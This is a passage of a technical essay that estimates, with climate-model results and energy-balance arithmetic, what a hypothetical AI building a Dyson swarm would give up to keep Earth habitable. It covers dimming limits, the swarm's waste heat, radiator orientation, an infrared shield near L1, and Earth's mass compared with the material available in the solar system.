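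Land plants also help keep Earth from freezing, because they are darker than bare rock. In *Interaction between vegetation and Snowball phases in the late Proterozoic Earth* (2026), a simulated Earth with today's continents stripped to bare granite froze at 95 percent of today's sunlight if carbon dioxide was below 400 parts per million, which is slightly less than the present level.

Farming would fail well before the oceans froze. At 1.5 °C of cooling for each percent of sunlight lost, a 4 percent loss would cool Earth by about 6 °C, making it roughly as cold as the last ice age. People took up farming only after that ice age ended. Limiting dimming to about 3 percent seems reasonable if large-scale agriculture is to survive, but this figure is a judgement and does not come from a model.

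### Where the oceans boil or escape

Extra sunlight can remove the oceans in two ways. In a moist greenhouse, water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks it apart and the hydrogen escapes to space. In a runaway greenhouse, the oceans evaporate completely.

A runaway greenhouse is possible because a very humid atmosphere can radiate only a limited amount of heat. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) explains that once water vapour blocks infrared light at every wavelength, only the upper troposphere can radiate to space. It emits at most about 282 watts per square metre, however hot the surface becomes. If Earth absorbs more than that, it keeps warming until the water is gone.

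That limit is only about 40 watts per square metre above today's absorbed flux, but real air is not humid everywhere. Dry air sinks over the subtropics and lets more heat escape. Leconte and colleagues included this effect in a three-dimensional model and found that the runaway began when average incoming sunlight rose from 341 to about 375 watts per square metre, an increase of 10 percent.

Simpler models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column, put the thresholds much lower, at 1.5 percent more sunlight for a moist greenhouse and 6 percent for a runaway, according to *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* (2019). They leave out the dry regions and much of what clouds do, so the three-dimensional results deserve more weight, although those results disagree with one another. In simulations by Wolf and Toon, described in *Dependence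 of the onset of the runaway greenhouse effect* (2018), the moist greenhouse began at 19 percent more sunlight and the climate stayed stable up to 21 percent.

Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, ran 29 simulations to find out how long plants can survive as the Sun ages and brightens. With carbon dioxide fixed at 400 parts per million, the average surface temperature rose as follows:

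| Extra sunlight | Average temperature |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15 °C |
| 4.4% | 23 °C |
| 9.1% | 28 °C |
| 14.3% | 36 °C |
| 20% | 75 °C |

One climate modelling study uses 50 °C as the limit for most land plants and 65 °C as the limit for all of them. Interpolating between its simulations puts these limits at about 16 and 18.5 percent more sunlight. The study's measure of habitability for complex life improves up to 14.3 percent, because the polar regions turn green. That measure is generous, since an average temperature of 36 °C would make much of the planet deadly to people. For farming, a limit of about 4 percent is safer, and even then crops would have to move far towards the poles.

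The table below gives the results for all three meanings of "habitable". The last column converts the extra sunlight into absorbed heat, at 2.4 watts per square metre for each 1% increase in sunlight.

| What survives | Less sunlight | More sunlight | Equivalent added heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's climate, within 1–2 °C | 0.6–1.3% | 0.6–1.3% | 1.5–3 W/m² |
| A biosphere with farming | about 3% | about 4% | about 10 W/m² |
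| Open water at the surface | 4–10% | 10–21% | 24–50 W/m² |

If liquid water under ice also counts, there is almost no lower limit on sunlight. Obase and colleagues estimate that the ice on a frozen but sunlit ocean would stop thickening at about 1,000 metres, because heat from Earth's interior keeps the water below it liquid. In permanent darkness the ice could grow more than 5 kilometres thick, enough to freeze most of the ocean to the bottom, but that would take about 100,000 years.

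### Using the tolerance

An AI could widen these limits by adjusting carbon dioxide as well as sunlight. Quadrupling carbon dioxide would roughly cancel a 4 percent dimming. Removing it would offset extra heat, but plants need it to grow. In the simulations by Haqq-Misra and Wolf, keeping Earth near its present temperature with 4.4 percent more sunlight required cutting carbon dioxide to 135 parts per million, below the traditional minimum of 150 for the type of photosynthesis that most plants use. With 9.1 percent more sunlight, carbon dioxide had to fall to 34 parts per million, which would leave mainly plants such as maize and sugar cane.

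The builder would gain little by dimming Earth on purpose. Trimming the edge of the gap until Earth loses 1 percent of its light shrinks the gap by only about 1.8 percent, and a 3 percent loss shrinks it by about 5 percent. The tolerance is more useful as a margin for error. In a full swarm whose collectors turn edge-on as they cross the cone, about one in a hundred could fail to turn without dimming Earth beyond the strictest limit.

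### The light that plants need

Photosynthesis uses light with wavelengths of about 400 to 700 nanometres, which carries a little under half of the Sun's energy. Keeping Earth at a tolerable temperature is therefore a separate requirement from supplying enough light for photosynthesis.

For small changes in sunlight, temperature is a tighter limit than the amount of light plants need. A leaf in full sun often has more light than it can use, but the shaded leaves below it do not, so the growth of a whole field falls roughly in proportion to the light. Three percent less sunlight would reduce a harvest by about 3 percent through lack of light, and probably by much more through cold.

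A typical leaf needs about 1 percent of full daylight just to replace the sugar it burns to stay alive. Shade plants need less, and some algae need far less. A plant that gets less light than it needs lives on its reserves. In complete darkness, crops would die within weeks or months even on a warm planet, while seeds and dormant plants could last longer.

### How fast Earth would cool in the dark

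Warming the air above each square metre of ground by 1 °C takes about 10 million joules. Without sunlight, the air would still radiate 240 watts per square metre, so it would cool by about 2 °C a day at first. Places far from the sea would freeze within a week or two. Coasts would take longer because the ocean would keep warming the air.

Marotzke and Botzet (2007), in *Present-day and ice-covered equilibrium states in a comprehensive climate model*, simulated Earth's climate with sunlight cut to a ten-thousandth of its normal strength. Within about five years, the yearly average temperature was −20 °C or colder almost everywhere on land. Much of the tropical ocean stayed open until about year 10, then froze quickly, and no open water remained by year 15. Land temperatures then fell below −100 °C.

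It may seem surprising that the oceans cool in years instead of centuries. Water that cools at the surface sinks, and warmer water rises to replace it, so the whole depth loses heat together. In the simulation the ocean lost nearly 10¹⁷ watts at first. At that rate, cooling 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of seawater from its average of about 3.6 °C to 0 °C takes

(1.4 × 10²¹ × 4,000 × 3.6) ÷ 10¹⁷ ≈ 2 × 10⁸ seconds

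or about six years. The simulated ocean took ten.

When Marotzke and Botzet restored full sunlight in year 12 of their simulation, with ice over two-thirds of the ocean, nearly all of it melted within 25 years. When they waited until the ocean had frozen completely, normal sunlight no longer melted the ice, even with ten times as much carbon dioxide. A hundred times as much carbon dioxide did melt it, but the model kept the ice less than about 8 metres thick, which made it easier to melt.

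### A growing swarm with no gap

If a swarm spreads its collectors evenly around the Sun, its covering fraction is also the fraction of sunlight that Earth loses. Lasting harm to today's climate therefore begins at a covering fraction of about 1 percent, and farming is in danger at about 3 percent. If the swarm grows by doubling, the time left until full coverage is short:

log₂(100 ÷ 1) ≈ 6.6 doublings

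log₂(100 ÷ 3) ≈ 5.1 doublings

People would have about five years between the first serious threat to farming and total darkness if the doubling time were one year, and about five months if it were one month. Growth may not be this regular, but most of the work in the 2013 swarm design's 31-year schedule also falls in the last four years.

Thermometers would give poor warning of a fast-growing swarm. By the time the swarm covers a fraction c of the Sun, Earth has lost, in total, as much sunlight as it normally receives in about 1.4 × c doubling times. For monthly doubling and 3 percent coverage, that is only 1.3 days of sunlight. In the simulations that Lange and Quaas studied, Earth lost about as much in the first month and cooled by roughly a quarter of a degree. Satellites that measure sunlight would detect the swarm much sooner. The Sun's output varies by about 0.1 percent over its 11-year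 cycle, so a steady loss of 0.3 percent would stand out more than eight doublings before the swarm covered the Sun completely.

An uneven swarm could harm Earth earlier or later in its construction than an even one. Over a year, the sunlight that reaches Earth passes through a band covering only 0.7 percent of a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. Filling that band alone with collectors would put Earth in complete darkness. Collectors that stayed in Mercury's orbital plane, which is tilted 7 degrees from Earth's, would pass in front of the Sun for only about a week, twice a year.

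To protect today's climate, the builder has to start clearing the gap by the time the swarm reaches about a hundredth of its final size, when doing so still takes very few resources. After ten years of darkness on Earth, opening a full gap could still keep the oceans from freezing over, but the crops and forests would already be dead.

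## The swarm's waste heat and Earth's temperature

Clearing a gap in the swarm restores Earth's sunlight, but some of the swarm's waste heat still reaches Earth. A finished swarm radiates about as much power as the Sun, but as infrared. How much of it falls on Earth depends mainly on whether the swarm lies inside or outside Earth's orbit and on which way its radiators point.

### A swarm inside Earth's orbit with no gap

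Suppose a swarm closer to the Sun than Earth catches all the sunlight and radiates the heat evenly in all directions. By the time the infrared reaches Earth's distance, it has spread out exactly as the sunlight used to:

L / 4πd² ≈ 1,361 W/m²

The swarm's size and temperature drop out. Averaged over the globe, this is 340 watts per square metre, the same as the sunlight Earth receives today. Earth reflects 30 percent of sunlight, but air, water, rock and even snow absorb nearly all infrared at these wavelengths. The absorbed flux would therefore rise from 240 to about 340 watts per square metre, and Earth would radiate that much at

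T = (340 ÷ 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^¼ ≈ 278 K

or 5 °C. Today's Earth radiates at −18 °C, and the greenhouse effect keeps its surface 33 degrees warmer than that. Infrared from a swarm would not get through the air as easily as sunlight does. Greenhouse gases would stop much of it on the way down, so most of the greenhouse effect would disappear and the ground would end up at roughly the temperature of the air above it. An average of about 5 °C is a crude estimate, but it is only ten degrees below the present average. Earth would be dark and most of its plants would die, while much of the ocean could stay liquid.

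Earth behind a finished swarm would cool towards the 3 kelvin of the cosmic background, as people often imagine, only if the Sun's energy left the solar system without passing near Earth. The simulations in which the oceans froze over within 15 years also leave out this energy, because nothing in them replaces the missing sunlight.

An online guess of −60 °C lies between these two pictures. It assumes that a third of the captured energy never comes out as heat, since the 2013 swarm design turns about a third of the sunlight into useful power. The simple balance gives a milder result:

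340 × ⅔ ≈ 227 W/m², so T ≈ 251 K

or −22 °C. The assumption is also doubtful, because even the useful power ends up as heat unless the AI beams it out of the solar system, for instance to push probes towards other stars.

Waste heat also changes what happens while a swarm with no gap is growing. When the swarm covers a fraction c of the Sun, Earth absorbs

240(1 − c) + 340c = 240 + 100c

watts per square metre. The infrared more than replaces the lost sunlight, at least in the total. The earlier thresholds of 1 percent coverage for today's climate and 3 percent for farming therefore apply to a swarm whose heat misses Earth. If the heat does reach Earth, the temperature changes slowly and the loss of light becomes the main danger. A swarm covering a tenth of the Sun would cost farmers about a tenth of their crops, and by then it would be only 3.3 doublings away from covering the Sun completely.

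### Sunlight and infrared together

If the builder opens a gap in the finished swarm and changes nothing else, Earth gets both kinds of light:

240 + 340 = 580 W/m²

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out in 2024 that a hole in the swarm to let sunlight through would leave Earth with its normal sunlight plus a similar amount of infrared.

Earth can radiate 580 watts per square metre only if the layer of air that radiates to space reaches 318 kelvin, or 45 °C, and the ground below would be hotter still. In the climate models, the oceans are lost when Earth absorbs 24 to 50 extra watts per square metre, and 340 extra watts is about seven times the upper figure. Those models add sunlight, which heats the ground more than infrared absorbed by the upper air does, so the oceans might survive somewhat more infrared. People and crops would not survive an average ground temperature above 45 °C.

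Dividing each tolerance by 340 gives the largest share of the swarm's normal infrared that may reach Earth:

| What survives | Tolerable extra heat | Share of the swarm's infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Today's climate, within 1–2 °C | 1.5–3 W/m² | 0.4–0.9% |
| A biosphere with farming | about 10 W/m² | about 3% |
| Open water at the surface | 24–50 W/m² | 7–15% |

The last column also gives the covering fractions at which a growing swarm with a gap and ordinary radiators becomes too hot for Earth. A builder who starts clearing the gap at 1 percent coverage to protect Earth's sunlight has to start controlling the heat at about the same time. Otherwise the gap makes Earth hotter. With half the Sun covered, Earth would absorb 410 watts per square metre with a gap and 290 without one.

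### A swarm outside Earth's orbit

A swarm beyond Earth's orbit needs no gap to let sunlight through to Earth, because the light reaches Earth first. The swarm loses only the light Earth intercepts, which is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. However, the swarm now surrounds Earth and radiates waste heat onto it.

A complete shell at R astronomical units must radiate the Sun's whole output from its outer surface, at 1,361/R² watts per square metre. If the inner surface is equally warm, it radiates inward at the same rate. That heat lands on other parts of the shell, with no net gain or loss to the shell, but it fills the space inside. Every square metre of Earth's surface therefore receives 1,361/R² watts, day and night. Sunlight has to be divided by four to average it over Earth's surface, but this heat does not, because it comes from all directions.

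Moving the shell outward reduces this heat but increases the area it must cover. A sphere at 1 AU has about 550 million times Earth's surface area, which Anders Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ* rounds to 600 million. The table compares shells farther out with a complete swarm at Mercury's distance. The warming figures use the earlier estimate of 1.5 °C for each 1% increase in sunlight, or about 0.6 °C for each extra watt per square metre.

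| Distance | Shell temperature | Extra heat on Earth | Warming | Area, relative to Mercury's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 AU | 279 K | 340 W/m² | far too hot | 27 times |
| 10 AU | 125 K | 14 W/m² | about 8 °C | 670 times |
| 20 AU | 88 K | 3.4 W/m² | about 2 °C | 2,700 times |
| 30 AU | 72 K | 1.5 W/m² | about 1 °C | 6,000 times |

Earth would absorb 580 watts per square metre if the shell were at 2 AU, the same as with an inner swarm that has a gap. The shell would have to be about 12 AU from the Sun, beyond Saturn, to allow farming on Earth, and 21 to 30 AU from the Sun, between Uranus and Neptune, to keep today's climate.

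### Peters's solar-panel sphere

*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) examines a sphere whose collectors are silicon solar panels. It calculates their temperature from an energy balance, in which all the energy the panels absorb leaves as electricity or radiation. Temperature matters because hot solar cells convert light poorly. According to pv magazine, Peters models the panels as a grey body, which absorbs only part of the light that hits it, joined to a black outer layer that sheds the heat. The best semiconductor for a sphere at 1 AU would convert at most 25 percent of the sunlight, at about 400 kelvin.

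Peters concludes that life on Earth could continue only if the sphere lay beyond Earth's orbit, and that even then Earth would need planetary temperature control. As a compromise, Peters proposes a partial sphere at 2.13 AU, beyond Mars, covering 22 percent of the sky around the Sun. It would use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, or 0.46 kilograms per square metre, in a layer 0.2 millimetres thick, about the same as an ordinary solar cell. It would deliver 15.6 × 10²⁴ watts of electricity, 4 percent of the Sun's output, and Peters estimates that it would warm Earth by less than 3 °C.

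The most repeated result from this work is that a complete sphere would warm Earth by 140 °C, but press accounts disagree about where that sphere would be. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* puts it outside Earth's orbit, while Project Dyson's *New Scientific Research Shapes Our Dyson Swarm Strategy* (2026) puts it inside. Only a sphere outside Earth's orbit fits the energy balance. An inner swarm raises the temperature at which Earth radiates to space by about 23 °C if the swarm has no gap and by about 63 °C if it has one. A shell just outside Earth's orbit can warm Earth much more, and would warm it by 140 °C at about 1.1 AU, or 1.2 AU if the calculation starts from Earth's surface temperature instead of its radiating temperature.

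The figure for the partial sphere is harder to reproduce. Sunlight at 2.13 AU delivers 300 watts per square metre. If a panel radiates equally from both faces, 150 watts leave from the side facing inward, and such panels fill 22 percent of Earth's sky:

0.22 × 150 ≈ 33 W/m²

The extra heat would warm Earth by about 8 °C without climate feedbacks and by roughly 20 °C with them. Exporting all the electricity would still leave about 27 watts per square metre of extra heat.

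Peters's lower figure probably comes from the two-layer design, which sends little heat inward if the black outer layer does most of the radiating. Earth's warming stays below 3 °C if no more than about 15 percent of the heat leaves from the sunward face, or about 7 percent once feedbacks are included. The same design would not help in a complete sphere, because heat radiated inward cannot escape and is reflected until the walls absorb it. It therefore builds up to the level that black walls would produce. One design can thus give both 140 °C for a complete sphere and less than 3 °C for a partial one.

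Treating the infrared as if it fell only on Earth's disc, like sunlight, also gives a small warming, about 2 °C, because it divides the 33 watts by four. But this assumption conflicts with Peters's other result, because it would mean a complete sphere could not warm Earth by more than about 70 °C, wherever it was.

Using the partial sphere to spare Earth would mean leaving 78 percent of the sunlight uncollected. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be $133 billion. Peters chose the sphere's size with the supply of silicon in mind, so most of this loss is not for Earth's sake. An AI that could build a complete swarm, but built the partial sphere to spare Earth, would be giving up that sunlight for Earth's sake.

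### Pointing the radiators away from Earth

Earth intercepts only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the heat from an inner swarm. An ideal radiator that sent heat in every direction except towards Earth would lose that fraction of its cooling capacity. Real surfaces control the direction of their heat less precisely. A flat black plate radiates over half the sky, most strongly perpendicular to its surface and not at all parallel to it.

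The edge is useful, because a collector, the Sun and Earth always lie in a common plane. A radiator plate set in that plane is edge-on to both the Sun and Earth, so it takes in almost no sunlight and sends almost no heat to Earth. Compared with a source that radiates evenly, a plate tilted by a small angle δ out of this plane sends Earth a fraction

2 sin δ

of the heat. To protect today's climate, the plates have to stay within about 0.13 to 0.25 degrees of the right direction. For farming, 0.8 degrees is enough. Spacecraft already point their instruments far more accurately than this.

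The back of the solar panel is a bigger problem than aiming the plate. At any moment, 31 percent of the collectors in a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun have their outer sides turned towards Earth. Those sides need enough insulation to block 99 percent of the heat they would otherwise give off, and that heat has to be carried from the panel to the plate. Wright assumes the simplest arrangement, in which each collector radiates from its back. Adding a separate plate of the same size could nearly double the material in a very thin collector. If the swarm keeps pace with Earth, the same 31 percent of the collectors always face it, and only they need the extra parts. On ordinary orbits, every collector faces Earth at some point, so they all need them.

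A builder who does not want to add area can radiate in fewer directions at a higher temperature. By the fourth-power rule for radiation, using half the directions takes 2^¼, or 1.19 times the temperature. At Mercury's distance that means going from 633 to 753 kelvin. Wright gives the upper limit on the share of sunlight that a swarm can turn into work as

η = 1 − T/T_sun

with T_sun about 5,770 kelvin. The limit falls from 89 to 87 percent, so the swarm loses only about 2 percent of its work. Computers lose more, because the minimum heat that a conventional computer gives off when it erases a bit is proportional to its temperature. The swarm could do about 18 percent fewer operations.

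Blain (2024), in *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?*, considers a more extreme version, in which a civilisation hides its star from alien astronomers. Heat engines keep most of the structure cool and send much hotter exhaust radiation away from any observers. Because light carries momentum, the exhaust pushes the star. Blain calculates that sending the Sun's whole output in one direction for a billion years would accelerate the Sun to 20 kilometres a second. Two opposite exhausts would cancel the push, and to spare Earth, an AI could aim them above and below the plane of Earth's orbit.

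The collectors and the radiators can also be in different places. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes collectors close to the star that send their power by laser to distant factories, which give off the heat. Compact factories scattered in all directions at 20 AU would add less than 1 watt per square metre on Earth, because most of their heat would escape through the gaps between them.

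The collectors cannot beam away all the energy they absorb. Under Wright's limit for work that leaves the swarm, about 5 percent of the sunlight must come out as heat if the collectors are at Mercury's distance, and about 3 percent if they are at 1 AU. If that heat spreads evenly, Earth would receive about 18 or 9 watts per square metre, respectively. With collectors that are one-third efficient, like those in the 2013 design, it would receive 227 watts per square metre. Beaming the power away could therefore just about save farming if the collectors were nearly perfect, but would not be enough by itself to keep today's climate.

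### An infrared shield near Earth

Blocking an inner swarm's heat close to Earth takes fewer resources than redesigning every collector. A swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would fill a disc in Earth's sky extending 23 degrees from the Sun in every direction, and a shield would have to cover the whole disc.

The best place is near L1, where a shield can stay between the Sun and Earth all year. Infrared pushes on a mirror just as sunlight does, and a very thin foil would blow away. A foil of about 50 grams per square metre would balance about 2.2 million kilometres from Earth. At that distance, the shield needs a radius of

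6,900 km + 2.24 million km × tan 22.8° ≈ 950,000 km

The first term allows for Earth's own width. The area is about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ square metres and the mass

2.8 × 10¹⁸ m² × 0.05 kg/m² ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ kg

which is as much as an asteroid about 50 kilometres across, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ of Earth's mass.

The builder can leave a hole at the centre of the shield, because all the sunlight bound for Earth passes through a circle there 17,000 kilometres in radius. The shield therefore doesn't need special glass that passes sunlight and stops infrared. The hole also lets in some infrared from the collectors around the gap, but this adds only about 0.1 watts per square metre averaged over Earth.

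The foil has to reflect the heat. A black shield would absorb it, warm up and radiate half of it from the side facing Earth. Since the shield would be much cooler than the swarm, Earth would receive about 26 watts per square metre instead of 340, which is still too much for farming. A metal foil that absorbs 3 percent of the infrared would pass on less than 1 watt per square metre.

Centauri Dreams' *'Shielding Swarms' & SETI Observables* (2016) describes shields of a similar mass, made of swarms of objects, mostly ice. A swarm could be as large as a planet but have 10⁻⁸ of Earth's mass. Ice strongly absorbs far infrared, so such a shield passing in front of its star would block much more infrared than visible light. However, ice would not last behind a finished Dyson swarm. If it absorbed all the infrared arriving near Earth and radiated from both sides, it would reach about 330 kelvin (58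 °C).

How much the foil shield adds to the swarm's mass, proportionally, depends on how heavy the rest of the swarm is. The 2013 design has about 1.7 × 10²³ kilograms of mirrors, and the shield would add less than a millionth to that. A swarm of sails light enough to hover has a mass of only about 6 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, and the shield would add 0.2 percent. The shield's area is 0.007 percent of the swarm's, which is five times the fraction of sunlight lost through the gap at Mercury's distance and 150,000 times Earth's share of sunlight.

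The ring of collectors that would catch stray sunlight at 0.99 AU could also block much of the infrared if it had foil on the side facing Earth. It lies almost where the shield has to be, and it has a hole in the middle for the same reason the shield would.

A swarm closer to the Sun would fill less of Earth's sky, but its gap would let out more sunlight. At 0.1 AU, the shield's radius would shrink to about 230,000 kilometres and its area to one seventeenth of what it was.

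None of this works for a complete shell outside Earth's orbit. The shell's heat arrives from every side, and a shield that surrounded Earth to reflect it would also trap Earth's own heat. Earth has to shed 240 watts per square metre, which requires a colder sky, but a shell at 2 AU would be at 279 kelvin, warmer than the layer of air that radiates Earth's heat to space today.

Wright suggests that a device called an optical circulator might avoid this. Light that enters by one opening leaves by a second, but light that enters by the second leaves by a third, so the device can take in light without sending any back along the same path. A shell lined with circulators could absorb everything from inside and release heat only to the outside, and its interior would then be as cold as interstellar space. Moving Earth's heat to warmer radiators would take energy, but the shell has the Sun's whole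 output available. Wright offers circulators as proof that physics allows such a shell, but does not design one. A builder would have to cover the entire shell with circulators.

### Letting through less sunlight

The builder can also offset waste heat by dimming the sunlight. Each percent of the swarm's normal infrared that still reaches Earth adds 3.4 watts per square metre, which 1.4 percent less sunlight would cancel. If people accepted 10 percent less sunlight, Earth could take 7 percent of the infrared without receiving more heat in total. This barely shrinks the gap, but radiators and shields would only have to reduce the infrared to 7 or 8 percent of its normal level, instead of less than 1 percent.

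Plants use wavelengths that carry less than half of the Sun's energy, so dimming all wavelengths equally would block useful light unnecessarily. A filter across the hole near L1 that let through only the useful wavelengths would cut Earth's absorbed sunlight to about 100 watts per square metre. Earth could then absorb roughly 40 percent of the infrared arriving from the swarm without overheating. The filter would need less than a thousandth of the shield's area.

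Keeping the total energy Earth absorbs the same would not preserve today's climate exactly. Sunlight warms the ground most at midday and in the tropics, and evaporates the water that later falls as rain. Infrared that the air absorbs high up warms the ground less and evaporates less water, so replacing much of the sunlight with it would probably reduce rainfall.

### Reusing the heat in several shells

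Some writers imagine a computer made of nested shells, with each outer shell running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Robert Bradbury called this a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls. The question for Earth is whether one of the shells has to be nearby.

Wright finds that extra shells do not help a computer that gives off the minimum heat per operation. A single outer shell can do as many operations as the whole set, and if the engines are imperfect, the inner shells reduce the total. Extra shells do help with other activities, such as keeping living things alive or running less efficient computers, because each shell can reuse most of the energy at a lower temperature. Wright calculates that five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin could do 3.56 times as much work as the Sun's output would seem to allow.

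The 300-kelvin shell would be at about 1.7 AU and put 459 watts per square metre on Earth. The builder does not have to give it up, though. Changing the first two temperatures to 1,500 and 500 kelvin puts those shells at 0.07 and 0.62 AU, both inside Earth's orbit, and the total work is

0.75 + 0.67 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.67 ≈ 3.58

times the Sun's output, slightly more than before. Each number is the fraction of the energy that one shell can turn into work. The next shell out, at 100 kelvin, would be at about 15 AU and add 5.7 watts per square metre, which farming could survive. The foil near L1 would need about 3.5 times the area, because the shell at 0.62 AU would fill more of the sky.

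### A colder, larger swarm

Lowering the temperature of a swarm inside Earth's orbit does not reduce the heat reaching Earth, because the same power still flows outward past the planet. A shell outside Earth's orbit is colder the farther out it is, and both the lower temperature and the greater distance help keep Earth cool. Whether building farther out adds to the energy and matter needed to keep Earth habitable depends on what the AI would have built anyway.

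A larger shell is colder and gets more out of the same sunlight. Its temperature is

T = T_sun √(R_sun / R)

so the limit on work rises from 89 percent at Mercury's distance to 98.5 percent at 20 AU, a small gain for 2,700 times the area. Computing improves more, by a factor of about 8, because each operation also takes less energy. The gain per square metre still falls steeply. In *Dyson Spheres* (2020), Wright estimates that doubling the computing rate of a large shell takes 16 times the material.

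A complete shell at 20 AU would have nearly nine times Earth's mass if it were as thick as Peters's silicon panels. With collectors as light as statites, it would need about a quarter of Mercury's mass. Wright expects the trade-off between mass and performance to keep most swarms at about 100 kelvin or warmer. A complete shell at exactly 100 kelvin would warm Earth by 3 or 4 °C, so even an AI with enough material to build that far out would have to build somewhat farther out to protect today's climate. An AI short of material would do better to build close to the Sun and put up the foil.

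## Earth's mass compared with the material available

An AI that spares Earth gives up 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms of rock and iron. Whether that loss matters depends on how heavy its collectors are and which other bodies it can take apart.

### Earth's share of the matter

The Sun has 99.9 percent of the solar system's mass, and Jupiter and Saturn have most of the rest. Earth makes up 3 parts in a million of the total, 0.22 percent of the mass of the eight planets and 51 percent of the mass of the four rocky ones, based on the masses in *Numbers about the solar system III*, a table from IMCCE, the French institute that calculates planetary orbits.

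The first two shares understate Earth's usefulness, because the Sun, Jupiter and Saturn are mostly hydrogen and helium. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) points out that builders would probably want heavier elements for their structures.

Astronomers call every element heavier than helium a heavy element, and they infer the amount in the giant planets from gravity and other measurements. Helled and Howard (2024), in *Giant planet interiors and atmospheres*, review models in which Jupiter contains 18 to 45 Earth masses of heavy elements, Uranus 11 to 13 and Neptune 13 to 15.5. For Saturn, Aguichine, Mousis and Canup (2026) use a range of 16.5 to 26 in *Saturn's Formation at the Carbon Dioxide Iceline*. *Simultaneous Evolutionary Fits for Jupiter and Saturn Incorporating Fuzzy Cores* (2024) estimates that heavy elements make up 14 percent of Jupiter's mass and 26 percent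 of Saturn's, or about 45 and 25 Earth masses, near the top of both ranges. Together the four planets contain about 60 to 100 Earth masses of heavy elements, at least twice what Sandberg assumed in the older *Dyson Sphere FAQ*.

The Sun contains 4,700 to 5,300 Earth masses of heavy elements, including about 430 Earth masses of iron, if all of it has the same composition as its outer layers. Heavy elements make up 1.40 percent of those layers by mass according to *Solar chemical composition* (2026) and 1.60 percent according to *The Chemical Composition of the Sun* (2025). An AI could get this material only by star lifting, which means removing matter from the Sun.

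The last column applies each share to Arnault's $170 billion, of which Earth's sunlight came to $77.

| What counts as available | Earth's share | Same share of Arnault's fortune |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun and all the planets | 0.0003% | $510,000 |
| Heavy elements in the Sun and planets | 0.02% | $34 million |
| All eight planets | 0.22% | $380 million |
| Heavy elements in the planets | 1.0–1.7% | $1.7–2.8 billion |
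| The four rocky planets | 51% | $86 billion |

The bottom row applies to a builder that can mine only solid ground fairly near the Sun, which is probably how any builder would start. All these shares are much larger than Earth's share of the sunlight, but they are a loss only if the AI runs out of material.

### How much material a swarm needs

A swarm's mass M is its areal density μ, meaning the mass of one square metre of collector, multiplied by its area:

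M = μ × 4πr² × c

Here r is the distance from the Sun and c is the covering fraction. A complete sphere at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres, and the area grows with the square of the distance.

Statites are about the lightest option because, as Wright warns, sunlight would blow a much lighter swarm away unless the builder prevented it. At 1.5 grams per square metre, a complete swarm of reflecting statites at Mercury's distance has a mass of 6.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, less than the 9.3 × 10¹⁹ kilograms in the asteroid Hygiea alone. Collectors this light might not need much steering machinery to stay pointed at the Sun, since McInnes finds that slightly conical reflectors can hold their orientation passively, whether orbiting or hovering.

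The silicon cells in Peters's partial sphere are 300 times heavier, at 0.46 kilograms per square metre. Peters told pv magazine that the solar system has enough material for a Dyson sphere, and the arithmetic supports this even without using Earth. Completing the sphere at 2.13 AU would take 5.9 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. If Venus and Mars are about 15 percent silicon, they contain roughly 8 × 10²³ kilograms of it.

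The 2013 design in several earlier calculations comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours*. They spread half of Mercury's mass over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, which gives 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They call this ample, because they expect the real structure to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of stiffer struts.

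Dyson's design is at the heavy end because he wanted a sphere people could live on. He calculated that Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at 2 AU, would provide about 2,000 kilograms per square metre, enough for a layer two or three metres thick with room for all the machinery. This figure counts hydrogen and helium as building material. Jupiter's heavy elements alone would provide only 95 to 240 kilograms per square metre at that distance.

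| Design | Areal density | Distance | Total mass, in Earth masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflecting statites | 1.5 g/m² | 0.387 AU | 0.00001 |
| Silicon cells, 22% coverage | 0.46 kg/m² | 2.13 AU | 0.02 |
| Mirrors made from Mercury | 3.9 kg/m² | 0.387 AU | 0.03 |
| Habitable shell | about 2,000 kg/m² | 2 AU | 318 |

*Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026), a paper on searching lunar soil for dust from destroyed alien swarms, gives a similar range of swarm masses, from one Jupiter mass down to 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms at 1 AU. Astronomers could not tell the two extremes apart by their waste heat, because swarms that absorb the same light radiate the same power, whatever their thickness.

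Earth's mass starts to matter when a swarm needs more material than the other planets can supply. The next table gives the heaviest complete swarm an AI could build without Earth, assuming it can use all the rock and metal.

| Distance from the Sun | From Mercury, Venus and Mars | Adding the giant planets' heavy elements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.387 AU | 140 kg/m² | 8,400–14,000 kg/m² |
| 1 AU | 21 kg/m² | 1,300–2,100 kg/m² |
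| 2 AU | 5 kg/m² | 320–530 kg/m² |
| 20 AU | 0.05 kg/m² | 3–5 kg/m² |

At Mercury's distance, the AI would need Earth's material only if its collectors were as heavy per square metre as iron plate 18 millimetres thick, or 9 millimetres if half the other material turned out to be unusable. Collectors need far less mass than that. The available material could make enough of the 2013 mirrors to cover a sphere 2.3 AU in radius, or enough reflecting statites to cover one about 116 AU in radius, almost four times Neptune's distance from the Sun. Dyson's habitable shell would need three to five times the heavy elements in all the planets, and adding Earth would barely help.

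### Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury

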